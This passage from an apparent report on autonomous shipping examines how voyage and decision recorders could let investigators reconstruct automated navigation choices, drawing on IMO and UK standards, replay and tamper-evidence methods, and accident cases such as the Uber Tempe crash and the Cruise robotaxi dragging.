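Many ships already carry a protected recorder, the voyage data recorder (VDR). The current standard covers passenger ships and other ships of 3,000 gross tonnage and above, according to Maritime Professional's *Revised VDR Standards Commence July 2014*. IMO's *Adoption of Revised Performance Standards for Shipborne Voyage Data Recorders (VDRs)* (2012) requires the recorder to store data including position, speed, heading, depth, all AIS data, and the pictures on the main radar displays and the electronic chart. It must also store the alarms, the rudder and engine orders with the equipment's responses, VHF radio traffic, and conversation on the bridge.

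The recorder keeps this data in three places. A long-term copy inside the ship holds at least the last 30 days, and two protected capsules each hold at least the last 48 hours. One capsule is fixed to the ship, must withstand fire, shock, penetration and deep-sea pressure, and preserves its data for at least two years after recording stops. The other floats free if the ship sinks and preserves its data for at least six months. IMO's *Amendments to the Performance Standards for Shipborne Voyage Data Recorders (VDRs)* (2021) require the floating capsule to send a satellite distress alert as well, in recorders installed since July 2022. If the ship loses all power, a battery keeps the bridge microphones recording for two more hours.

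IMO wrote this standard for ships on which officers make the decisions, and the bridge audio is the closest it comes to recording their reasons. An officer may say "She's not turning" or ask the master for advice. A ship without a crew has no such conversation to record.

The list also omits most of what an autonomous navigation system does between sensing and steering. If the ship in the worked crossing held its course and hit the target, the VDR would contain the target's AIS reports, the radar picture and an unchanged rudder order. An investigator could not learn from these whether the tracker had combined the radar echo and the AIS report correctly, what DCPA the planner had calculated, or whether it had considered and rejected a turn to starboard. Some of these values might appear in a recorded radar or chart display, but the standard does not require them. It does require the settings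 of a heading or track controller, which show what course the autopilot was following but not why the planner had chosen it.

The standard also requires the type and version of each sensor connected to the recorder, but not the version of any planning software. It also does not cover camera images or what happens in a remote operations centre, where people ashore monitor or control the ship. Makers can add these items, because IMO allows extra data as long as it does not compromise the required data.

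### Proposals for fuller records

The Society of Maritime Industries' voluntary *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice* (2024) fills the gap ashore, with one list of data to record on the vessel and another for the centre. It mainly covers vessels under 24 metres, most of which are too small for the international VDR rule. The centre should record which centre is in control, every handover, the operators' discussions, a general view of the room and the images the operators saw. For the rudder and propulsion, the code lists the signal sent, the signal received and the equipment's response. An investigator could therefore tell whether an operator gave no order or gave one that never reached the ship.

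The code suggests the same minimum periods as the VDR standard, 30 days and 48 hours, but encourages owners to keep a full history. It recommends testing the recording equipment daily. Its list of data to record does not include the planner's calculations, the manoeuvres it rejected or the software version. The list in the previous edition, Maritime UK's *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice*, was nearly identical, so the 2024 revision did not add records of automated decisions.

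Version 9 of the code, now called the Guide to Best Practice, has no legal force, but several manufacturers report that clients require compliance when they negotiate contracts, according to the Society of Maritime Industries' *Maritime Autonomous Systems Regulatory Working Group (MASRWG)*. Riviera's *Updated Workboat Code provides guidance on remotely operated vessels* reports that the UK's separate Workboat Code requires working logs and voyage data recorders on remotely operated vessels.

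*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), from Winfield's group, proposes recording the high-level decisions of a robot's AI as well as its sensor readings and motor commands. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. Each entry has a date, a time and labelled fields. One field holds a numeric code for the robot's decision and a short text giving the reason. In the paper's example, a small wheeled robot turns left to avoid something on its right, and the recorded reason is "obstacle detected".

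Both the decision field and the reason are optional, which makes the draft less useful to investigators. Someone also has to write the reason. In a rule-based robot, a programmer can attach "obstacle detected" to the rule that triggers the turn. For a trained policy, the maker would need a separate method to produce the reason, and such methods raise doubts about whether the stated reason reflects how the policy made its decision.

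The draft sensibly allows data to flow only from the robot to the recorder, so a fault in the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. IMO similarly requires that a faulty VDR on a ship not degrade the equipment connected to it.

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, grades a system's transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups, including accident investigators. Broadly, the lower grades for investigators require a recording of what the machine did, and the higher ones add its decisions and the reasons for them. A shipowner could name a grade in a contract but would still have to specify which data the ship must record.

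A 2021 proposal in *Nature Machine Intelligence* makes the recorder part of a wider audit trail. It also calls for companies to assess the risks before they deploy a system, according to Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021). An investigator could then compare a ship's recorded encounter with the hazards the system's maker had foreseen. The proposal relies on pressure from insurers, courts and customers, rather than a government mandate, to get companies to adopt it.

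A binding rule already exists for cars with automated lane-keeping. United Nations Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, requires them to have a data storage system separate from the recorder that captures a few seconds around a crash. The system logs events such as switching the automation on or off, a request for the driver to take over, a driver's override and an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry includes the time and software version, and some give the reason for the event. The log can show whether the driver or the automation was in charge, which is often the first dispute after a crash. It doesn't contain the images or the rejected manoeuvres that would explain a bad decision by the automation.

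| Scheme | Automated decisions | Software version | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO's VDR standard | Rudder and engine orders only | Sensors only | Bridge audio and the control station in use |
| UK industry code | Orders and responses only | Not listed | Audio, images and handovers at the remote centre |
| Ethical black box draft | Decision code and reason, both optional | Robot version, optional | Typed or spoken commands, optional |
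| UN rule for automated lane-keeping | Start and end of emergency manoeuvres | Required | Overrides and requests to take over |

None of these schemes would be enough to reconstruct a ship's choice of manoeuvre, although the MASS Code calls for logs that cover automated decision-making.

### A record of the crossing

A decision record stores the inputs, intermediate results, outputs, software version and human interventions for an automated decision. The example below covers the first moment of the worked crossing, when the system orders a 30-degree turn to starboard. The geometry comes from the worked crossing, and the other details are invented. The planner compares candidate manoeuvres and requires a passing distance of at least one nautical mile.

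| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:03:20.000 UTC, from satellite. Radar data 1.2 seconds old, AIS 6 seconds, camera 0.1 seconds |
| Own ship | Position, heading north, 12.0 knots |
| Raw reports | Radar echo at 5.64 miles, bearing 45.3°. AIS course 270°, 11.0 knots. Camera detection at 45.1°, confidence 0.83, with the image |
| Fused track | 4.00 miles east and 4.00 miles north, course 270°, 11.0 knots, estimated position error 0.03 miles |
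| Risk | DCPA 0.25 miles, TCPA 20.8 minutes, crossing from starboard, own ship gives way |
| Rejected manoeuvres | Hold course (passes at 0.25 miles). Starboard 5° (0.02 miles). Port 10° (0.78 miles, ahead of the target). Slow to 6 knots (1.60 miles, but a longer delay) |
| Chosen manoeuvre | Starboard 30° (1.33 miles, astern of the target) |
| Command | New heading 030°, unchanged by the safety filter. Rudder ordered 10° to starboard, rudder still amidships |
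| Software | Versions of the detector, tracker and planner, with their settings |
| Operating limits | Wind 14 knots (maximum 30). Visibility 8 miles (minimum 3). One ship tracked (maximum six) |
| Alerts | Collision risk, raised at 14:02:50 |
| People | One remote operator in control, who acknowledged the alert at 14:03:05 and gave no order. Delay on the link 0.6 seconds |

If the ship had failed to turn, an investigator could read through the entries in order to find where they went wrong. A radar echo without a matching track would point to the tracker. If the track was right and the DCPA wrong, the error was in the risk calculation. The planner could not have chosen a large turn to starboard if the list of candidates contained none. If the command was correct but the rudder stayed amidships for the next minute, the investigator should examine the steering gear.

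Different companies may have supplied the camera, the tracker and the planner, so locating the fault also narrows down who has to fix it. The investigator can do all this without an explanation of any network.

The log should cover people as carefully as it covers machines. An operator who acknowledged an alert at 14:03:05 had nearly 21 minutes to act before the closest approach, but only if the screen displayed the target correctly and the link was working. Without a record of both, the claim that the operator could have intervened is an assumption, and possibly an unfair one.

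Whether some rows can be filled in depends on the system's design. A planner that scores candidate manoeuvres can provide the data for the row on rejected manoeuvres, and so can a network that calculates Q-values. That row would be empty for the agent of Larsen and colleagues.

### Playing back and running again

The VDR standard requires playback software, which displays the recorded screens and readings on a laptop. Under the UK code, makers should similarly give investigators replay software without a licence fee. Playback shows an investigator what was on the screens, but it doesn't test the navigation software. To test it, an engineer has to feed the recorded inputs to the version that was running on the ship and see what it commands.

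The engineer loads that version with its settings and restores any data it had kept from earlier. In a simple tracker, for example, this data includes a Kalman filter's running estimates, which come to 20 numbers per ship. The engineer then supplies the inputs in the order the software originally received them and compares every output with the recorded one.

If the outputs match, the engineer has a working copy of the decision and can change conditions such as the target's speed. If they don't match, either the record is incomplete or the setup is wrong, and any counterfactual from that setup would be suspect. The intermediate results are worth storing, even though the software can recalculate them, because they are the only evidence that the replay is correct.

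If a changed input produces a different command, the engineer can't use the rest of the recording unchanged, because own ship would have moved differently and the target would have been at another range and bearing. The engineer can calculate new tracks fairly easily from the geometry. New camera images are much harder to produce because they need a simulator that can draw the sea realistically enough for the detector to respond as it would to a real scene.

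### What defeats replay

The most obvious obstacle to replay is a missing input. The draft standard by Winfield and colleagues suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and camera images every ten seconds or less often. That may be enough to understand a slow indoor robot, but a ship's detector that processes five images a second would use 50 in ten seconds, and the record would contain at most one of them. Similarly, a VDR records the finished radar picture, but the tracker may have worked on the signal behind it.

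Replaying a record of everything the sensors sent can still fail to reproduce a decision, because an overloaded computer may have skipped an image or received an AIS report late. The recorder therefore has to log which inputs the software processed, and when.

Changed software is easier to deal with, provided the maker plans for it. The maker has to keep the network's parameters, the settings, the supporting software and preferably a computer of the same type. The parameters take up little space; the docking network's 166,000 would fit in about 0.7 megabytes. The ethical black box draft puts the robot's version number in a single general record instead of in each entry, so after an update, old entries could appear to come from the new version.

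Some programs give slightly different results each time they run on the same inputs. Computers store fractions and large numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors, which run many neural networks, split long sums into parts and may add the parts in a different order each time. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which manoeuvre the system chooses when two have almost equal scores.

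Makers can often choose slower settings that make the program add numbers in the same order each time. If the program uses random numbers, the record should include the starting value used to generate them. If the command still varies between replays, the engineer should repeat the replay many times and report how often each command appears. Investigators would also want to know that the ship's choice had been so close.

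Clock drift causes a different kind of error. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains 1.7 seconds a day, or about 52 seconds in 30 days. In the worked crossing, a 30-second error in the time of the target's AIS position would shift the target's calculated position about 170 metres along its track. The calculated DCPA would then be 0.18 or 0.31 miles instead of 0.25, depending on the direction of the error.

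The order of events can matter more than the geometry. Suppose the ship's log records the turn at 14:10:03 and the remote centre's log records the operator's override at 14:10:05. The operator seems to have acted too late to cause the turn. But if the centre's clock was four seconds fast, the override came two seconds before the turn and may have caused it.

IMO handles timekeeping on the ship well by requiring an external time source, an internal clock synchronised to it, and a record of which one is in use. The UK code asks for external time at the remote centre as well. Winfield and colleagues store the robot's time beside the recorder's, so an investigator can work out the difference. Their sample log contains what must be a misprint, because the command to start running again has the same time as the earlier command to halt, although it comes at least 10.9 seconds later in the sequence.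 If a real log had this error, sorting it by time would put the two commands side by side.

### Detecting changes to the record

The owner and the maker may both face claims after a collision, and both may have had access to the data. IMO requires recorders to prevent tampering as far as practical and to record any attempt, but the standard doesn't specify a mathematical check that the data is unaltered.

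The usual check begins with a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 letters and digits from a file of any size. Changing the target's recorded speed from 11 knots to 12 would give a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. To protect a sequence of records, the recorder includes the previous hash in each new calculation:

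hashₙ = H(hashₙ₋₁ followed by recordₙ)

H is the hash function. If someone alters record 100, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. When the recorder overwrites old data, it must keep the hash of the last record it erased, or the remaining chain has no starting point.

A forger with control of the whole recorder could alter record 100 and recalculate every hash after it. Digital signatures make this harder because the forger would also need the secret key that the recorder uses to sign each hash, which is stored in a protected chip. Anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. The ship can also send its latest hash to an outside body ashore every minute, which at 32 bytes per hash would come to about 1.4 megabytes in 30 days. If someone later altered the records, the recalculated hashes would not match the copies ashore.

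The ethical black box draft offers weaker protection against tampering. It specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, which detects accidental damage to a record, but anyone who alters the record deliberately can recalculate the checksum to match.

Hashes and signatures prove only that the record hasn't changed since the recorder signed it. If the tracker reported a false position, the recorder would sign that too. A dishonest maker could also feed the recorder different data from what the planner used. An investigator can partly guard against this by checking that a faithful replay reproduces the recorded commands and that the tracks agree with other ships' recordings.

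### What it costs to keep

Some data takes up enough storage to justify complaints, but the rest does not. For example, a policy modelled on Yoshioka and Hashimoto's network, with ten numbers for each of six ships and three for the next waypoint, would receive 63 numbers every 5 seconds. At four bytes per number, each step would take 252 bytes, so the 518,400 steps in 30 days would take only about 131 megabytes.

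Eight cameras that each produce 10 megabits a second generate a total of 10 megabytes a second, or about 26 terabytes over 30 days.

| Data kept for 30 days | Storage |
|---|---|
| Policy inputs, 63 numbers every 5 seconds | 131 megabytes |
| Scores for 41 candidate manoeuvres on seven costs, every 5 seconds | 595 megabytes |
| Eight cameras, compressed to 10 megabits a second each | 26 terabytes |
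| Eight cameras, uncompressed (1,920 × 1,080 pixels, 30 images a second) | 3.9 petabytes |

Policy inputs take up so little room that makers can't reasonably object to storing them. At 252 bytes every 5 seconds, or about 400 bits a second, they would fit through even a slow satellite link. A ship could send them ashore continuously, and the copies ashore would survive if the ship and its recorder were lost.

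The policy's recorded inputs are enough to replay it. But if a fishing boat was missing from them, the engineer has to run the detector on the original images to find out why.

Compression can spoil that test. With eight cameras covering the horizon, each image spans 45 degrees. A 12-metre boat seen side-on at 3 miles would be only about five pixels wide, and compression could blur it. The detector might then miss a boat in the replay that it found at sea, or find one that it missed. Uncompressed video from eight cameras is too large to keep for a month. A neater solution is to run the detector on the same compressed images that the recorder stores, so that the replay uses the same input. The maker would have to test whether this made detection worse.

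Keeping images only when the system calculates a risk of collision would also save space, but it would lose the images when they are most needed, because the system calculates no risk for a ship it failed to detect. It is safer to record everything for a limited time and preserve the recording after a collision, a near miss or a late detection. The VDR's protected capsules must keep 48 hours of data, and compressed video for that period would take 1.7 terabytes. An ordinary solid-state drive can hold that much, although fitting it in a capsule that survives a fire would cost more.

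### A complete record without a reason

Critics can accept all this and still object that a record is not an explanation. An engineer might reproduce a late turn exactly and still not know why the network turned late. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Provision for investigation of incidents and accidents* makes the same distinction, stating that investigators need both access to the data and the ability to interpret it. The page gives no practical guidance yet, only the words "To be determined".

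Early supporters of recording sometimes overstated what it could explain. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) claims that a record of a robot's internal states before an accident would let an investigator discover "exactly why" the robot made a wrong decision. The paper is discussing an ethical governor, a component that reasons about whether an action is acceptable. The claim is plausible if the governor's internal states are statements such as "this action would injure a person". But a trained policy's internal states are hundreds of unlabelled numbers, from which an investigator could learn very little. The paper also says that researchers still have to work out what to record, how often and over what period.

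The objection is strongest against an end-to-end network, which steers directly from camera images. For such a network, half the rows in the example record, including the fused track and the rejected manoeuvres, might be blank. A maker could add outputs that list the ships in view, but the rudder command might not depend on them, just as the written reasoning of some driving models has little influence on the path.

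Even so, the record lets an engineer run tests on the network that would otherwise be impossible. The engineer can remove the other ship from the recorded images, fill the gap with sea and run the network again. If the rudder command stays the same, the network was not responding to that ship at that moment. The edited images have to look natural, or the network may respond to the editing. The ship can also carry an ordinary program that calculates DCPA and TCPA from radar and AIS and records them independently of the network. Those figures would show that information about the danger was available on board, though they wouldn't explain the network's choice.

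This reply is good enough for a safety investigation but less satisfying for a court that wants to judge the decision as it would judge an officer's. Such a court may find entries about what the owner knew more useful, such as alerts about late turns in earlier crossings. Keeping a full history, as the UK code suggests, would help because 30 days of data may not reach back to the first warning.

Makers of end-to-end networks will probably also pay more for storage. The policy takes images as input, so an engineer cannot replay a rudder command without the recorded video, which takes up terabytes.

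## What investigators have established from machine records

Past accidents are the best test of whether investigators can find the cause of a collision from a good record alone or also need an explanation of the network, but there are few at sea to draw on. As of October 2026, no published investigation appears to attribute a ship collision to a learned policy. That is little evidence of how safe such policies are, because hardly any are in service. Autonomous ships of any design are still rare. Japan had approved four for commercial operation without human pilots by late March 2026, according to *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation*, in which one of the project's backers claims a "two-lap lead" over other countries.

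The marine accidents so far have mostly involved small uncrewed craft. Detailed reconstructions of automated decisions have to come from car accidents instead.

### Collisions with uncrewed craft

On the evening of 10 August 2024, a 45-foot recreational boat traveling at about 20 knots on Lake Erie ran over a research craft owned by NOAA, the US agency for oceans and weather. The collision destroyed the research craft, a SeaTrac SP-48 nearly 16 feet long, and threw the boat's operator to the deck, causing minor injuries. Two days later, the Coast Guard was asking for details of the craft's collision avoidance system, according to a NOAA incident notice (2024).

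The craft effectively had no system for making navigation or collision-avoidance decisions. In its October 2026 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the craft "could not calculate decisions regarding navigation or operational action" (quoted in Schuler, 2026, *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*). The craft was in a hold mode, which returned it to preset waypoints whenever it drifted more than 150 feet, a distance a boat at 20 knots covers in under five seconds.

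The remote pilot who was supposed to be watching was working from home, and the uncrewed craft's navigational cameras and video recording were off, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*. The NTSB concluded that the craft had no proper lookout and that the boat's operator had little chance of seeing a hull that stood one foot above the water in three-foot waves. The craft's AIS signal would have revealed it, but the boat had no AIS and its radar mast was folded down, according to Swanson's *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* (2026).

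The NTSB found the cause without the missing video because there was no automated choice of manoeuvre to explain. The craft could not avoid traffic, and people had put it in a busy area without watching it closely. The NTSB recommended that NOAA match its monitoring to each craft's actual level of autonomy (Boating Industry, *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels*, 2026). If the craft had steered by a network that used camera images, however, investigators could not have replayed its decisions without the video.

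Much less is public about a collision between two drone boats during a US Navy test off California in July 2025. Reuters reported that one boat stalled and that, while officials tried to fix a software fault, another struck its starboard side and vaulted over the deck. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave before riding up. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025), which draws on the Reuters report, attributes the programme's accidents to software problems, communication failures and human error.

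These explanations come from people familiar with the programme, not from a published investigation. They also don't establish whether the moving boat failed to detect the stalled one, detected it but chose a bad manoeuvre, or ordered a good manoeuvre that never reached the engine. The video can't show which of these happened, but the moving boat's log could, if it kept one.

A UK investigation may produce a fuller account. Riviera reported that the Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) had opened an inquiry into a collision on 19 September 2025 between the crew transfer vessel *Iceni Legend* and the uncrewed survey vessel *X-18* in a North Sea wind farm. *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, published by the confidential incident reporting scheme CHIRP, describes a similar accident without naming the vessels. In that report, the crew transfer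 vessel was heading into the sun's reflection, and its crew reportedly did not see the low uncrewed craft, which sank immediately along with any log stored only on board.

Sometimes a navigation log would not contain the important decision. SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report* describes an uncrewed survey vessel that capsized on its way home after its operators extended the mission despite the marine team's concerns about the weather. A decision record could show the wind or waves exceeding the vessel's limits, but evidence of the commercial pressure that kept it at sea would be in emails and people's memories.

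### Gaps in conventional ships' records

Investigators of accidents to crewed ships have sometimes had to work with incomplete recordings. The container ship *Dali* lost electrical power on 26 March 2024 and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six road workers. At a briefing the next day, the NTSB said the ship's voyage data recorder had stopped storing sensor data at 01:24:59, as alarms sounded on the ship's bridge, and had started again at 01:26:02. At its reported speed of 8 knots, the ship would have travelled about 260 metres in those 63 seconds.

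The bridge microphones kept recording on backup power, so investigators could hear the helm orders. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, called the VDR basic compared with an aircraft's recorder, which might store a thousand measurements. Investigators found the cause of the power failure by examining the ship's electrical system with help from the equipment's manufacturer. Even an unbroken VDR recording would not have revealed it. In November 2025 the NTSB attributed the first blackout to a loose signal wire, which a label had prevented from seating properly in its terminal.

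Investigators could still examine the wire, so the gap in the *Dali*'s data hindered them less than the same gap might hinder the replay of an automated decision.

Crew members can fill some gaps in machine records too. In the same month, the offshore supply vessel *Jack Edwards* veered out of its lane at Georgetown, Guyana, and collided with a cargo ship. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB: Overlooking Degraded Steering System Caused 2024 Collision* (2026) reports that the vessel's systems did not log its steering alarms, so the NTSB could not review them. Officers told investigators that the alarms had been frequent throughout the voyage and that others had called them normal. They also described an officer's struggle with unfamiliar controls, during which he accidentally took control from the chief mate for 57 seconds. If an uncrewed ship had the same logging gap, investigators might have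 no evidence of the alarms.

Testimony isn't always available, however. After a US Coast Guard cutter hit a fishing boat in 2022, three of the cutter's senior crew declined to speak to investigators, according to National Fisherman, and the cutter had no VDR that could have partly replaced their testimony.

The loss of the *Verity* is the most relevant of these cases to the dispute over explanation. The small cargo ship collided with the larger *Polesie* in the North Sea in October 2023 and sank in under five minutes, killing five people. The *Verity* had no VDR because the rules did not require one for a ship of its age and size. The deaths and restrictions on interviews also kept the MAIB from fully exploring the reasoning of the *Polesie*'s watchkeeper, as The Maritime Executive's *UK Report on Fatal 2023 Collision Finds Vessels Did Not Follow Safety* (2026) explains.

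The MAIB still reached firm conclusions. It found that *Verity* should have kept clear, and that both watchkeepers accepted too small a passing distance when they had room for a larger one, then acted late and without making their intentions obvious. The MAIB could establish that the manoeuvres were late and unclear without knowing the watchkeepers' reasons. It went a little further when it said they were "willing to accept" the distance, because that infers a state of mind from what the ships did.

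Safety investigators evidently don't require a full account of a human officer's reasoning before publishing a finding, so it would be odd to require one from a network in every case. But the MAIB could rely on a shared understanding of how watchkeepers behave and what training and reminders might improve, and investigators have no comparable understanding of an unfamiliar network.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

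On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct what the software did. The system labeled objects it could not identify as "other."

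| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, by radar | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other, by lidar | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
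| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Without those positions it could not calculate her speed, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane for long enough, it assumed that she would continue along that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk.

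At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software classed the situation as an emergency. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, called action suppression, to prevent needless hard braking after false alarms. During that second, either the system was supposed to verify the danger or the operator was supposed to take over, but the car gave the operator no warning. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gently. Uber had programmed it to use full emergency braking only if that could prevent the collision.

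The logged speeds allow a rough calculation of how much each fault mattered. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. Uber limited emergency braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If the software had predicted the crossing at that moment and braked at once within those limits, the car would have stopped about 8 metres short of the pedestrian. With the one-second delay, it would have hit her at about 29 miles per hour. By 1.2 seconds before impact, braking without the delay would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 miles per hour to about 35.

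The bad prediction was therefore enough to make the collision almost unavoidable, and the delay could have caused one even after a good prediction.

The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the operator rather than the software. It gave the probable cause as her failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and lacking measures against the complacency that automation encourages. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one a few months before the crash. The NTSB also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

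Little of that came from the driving data. A camera facing the operator recorded where she was looking, and a streaming service's records showed that a television programme was playing on her phone. Investigators learned about the company's failings from interviews and company documents.

The investigators also depended on Uber to understand the software. A log can contain the word "bicycle" and a predicted path, but someone who knows the design has to explain that the software discards an object's earlier positions when its label changes. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep those positions and removed the delay. It then ran a newer version on the recorded sensor data and reported that this version detected Herzberg 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. An outsider could not have repeated the test without Uber's software.

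The NTSB's account doesn't explain why the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian. The bicycle, the darkness and her position in the road may all have contributed. Uber could correct the most dangerous consequence without knowing the cause, by making the software keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed.

### The Cruise robotaxi's second movement

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then moved forward and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour.

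Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm hired the engineering consultants Exponent to examine the taxi's data. Their reports, which Cruise published in January 2024, explain the second movement. The software detected a collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over out of traffic after that kind of collision. A side camera had the woman's legs in view, and the system briefly detected them but did not classify or track them as part of a person.

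The taxi stopped the second time because its software classified a difference in wheel speeds as a mechanical fault, not because it had detected her. The speeds differed because one wheel was turning against her leg. Without the internal data, someone watching a video of the accident might well have concluded that the taxi had noticed her, but a system with the same flaw might have dragged another person farther.

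Cruise acted quickly on the data, recalling the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changing how they responded after a collision. As at Uber, engineers could correct the response without publishing an explanation of why the perception network had failed to keep track of the legs.

Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. In meetings that day with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), staff tried to play the full video but did not mention the car's second movement. Poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the whole video. Cruise also gave journalists a shorter clip that ended before the dragging.

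The taxi's record was good enough to reveal the second movement within hours, but the DMV had no copy of the full video for eleven days. The DMV said that it learned about the movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October, after asking for it. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million over the omission. Later that year, Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay another $500,000 to settle a criminal case.

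### What each record could answer

The cases differ in what investigators could read directly, what they had to infer and where they needed the maker.

| Case | What the record showed | What investigators or others inferred | Where the maker's help mattered | What stayed unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Erie craft | Hold mode, with no onboard video of the approach | The boat's operator could not easily see the craft, and its hull probably returned little radar signal | Probably in describing the limits of the hold mode | What the cameras would have shown, and how early |
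| Navy drone boats | The impact, on video | Software, communication and human failures, according to unnamed sources | In supplying any logs and working software | What the moving boat detected and ordered |
| *Dali* | The time of the power failure and the orders on the bridge | A loose wire caused the first blackout | In examining the electrical equipment | Sensor readings for 63 seconds |
| Uber | Every classification and predicted path, and the braking | The operator's distraction and Uber's poor safety practices led to the crash | In explaining the design and rerunning the data | Why the classification kept changing |
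| Cruise | The wrong collision type, the decision to pull over and the wheel-speed fault | An attentive human driver would have stayed put after the impact | In supplying and interpreting nearly all the data | Why the network failed to keep track of the legs |

The Uber and Cruise cases support giving priority to recording. In both, investigators could use the record to locate a fault precisely enough for engineers to repair it, without having to explain a network's internal calculations. Attribution methods such as SHAP might have suggested why Uber's classifier switched between vehicle and bicycle, but this would have added little to the urgent recommendations.

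But both records were useful because the systems produced readable results between the sensors and the brakes. In the Uber case, the learned classifier's mistakes became dangerous because rules written by programmers discarded the earlier positions and delayed the braking. Engineers could find and change each rule. The Cruise car's decision to pull over also followed from a category that people had defined.

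A similar failure on a ship with a conventional tracker would probably be just as easy to trace. Suppose that in the worked crossing the detector keeps switching the target's label between fishing boat and buoy, and the tracker restarts each time. Without a reliable speed for the target, the planner cannot calculate a useful DCPA. A decision record would show the changing labels, the short-lived tracks and the missing DCPA, so an engineer could follow the fault from one to the next.

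An end-to-end network might produce none of these. If Uber's car had used one, its log might have contained only the images, the speed and the late braking. By editing and replaying the images, investigators might have discovered that the network responded late to people with bicycles outside crosswalks. But they would not have found a line of code that discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so Uber would have had no single rule to change.

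### An accident that a record could not explain

Neither car accident settles the dispute for end-to-end networks or learned manoeuvring policies. Settling it would require an accident in which only the network's choice went wrong.

In a hypothetical version of the worked crossing, a learned policy holds course until the ships collide. The recorded track of the target is accurate, the ship is within its operating limits, and no safety filter or operator has changed the command. The maker has kept the right software, and a replay reproduces the decision. When an engineer varies the encounter, the ship turns in time with the target at 10.8 or 11.2 knots, but not at 11 knots. It also fails at some other combinations of speed and bearing, with no pattern that anyone can describe.

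The investigator could prove that the network was at fault but could not tell other shipowners which encounters to avoid. Retraining might correct every failure the engineer had found. If another ship in the fleet then collided in a crossing that looked quite different, investigators would have reason to suspect that a common fault had remained in the network after retraining, but neither record could show what it was.

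Even that would not show that explaining the network is worthwhile, since a wider search of simulated encounters might find the remaining failures without it. Stronger evidence would come from an explanation that predicted failures the search had missed. For example, researchers might find that part of the network treated two ships on similar bearings as one, and predict from this which other encounters would end in a collision. If replays of those encounters then failed as predicted, investigators would have learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the records or ordinary testing.

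## Whether explanations help the people who supervise the ship

An explanation might also prevent an accident if it lets an officer on the bridge or a remote operator ashore recognise a bad manoeuvre and stop it. Sceptics expect explanations to add to these supervisors' workload, or to make them trust a system that is about to fail.

An operator supervising the ship has only minutes to judge a turn that an investigator could later study for months. Suppose that in the worked crossing the planner proposes the 30-degree turn to starboard and waits for approval. The closest approach is almost 21 minutes away, but the operator has to approve the turn within about 4 minutes and 20 seconds for own ship to pass a mile from the target. If the operator approves it after 11 minutes, the ships pass only half a mile apart. Before approving it, the operator has to notice the alert, find the target on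 the screen, judge the proposal and perhaps call the other ship.

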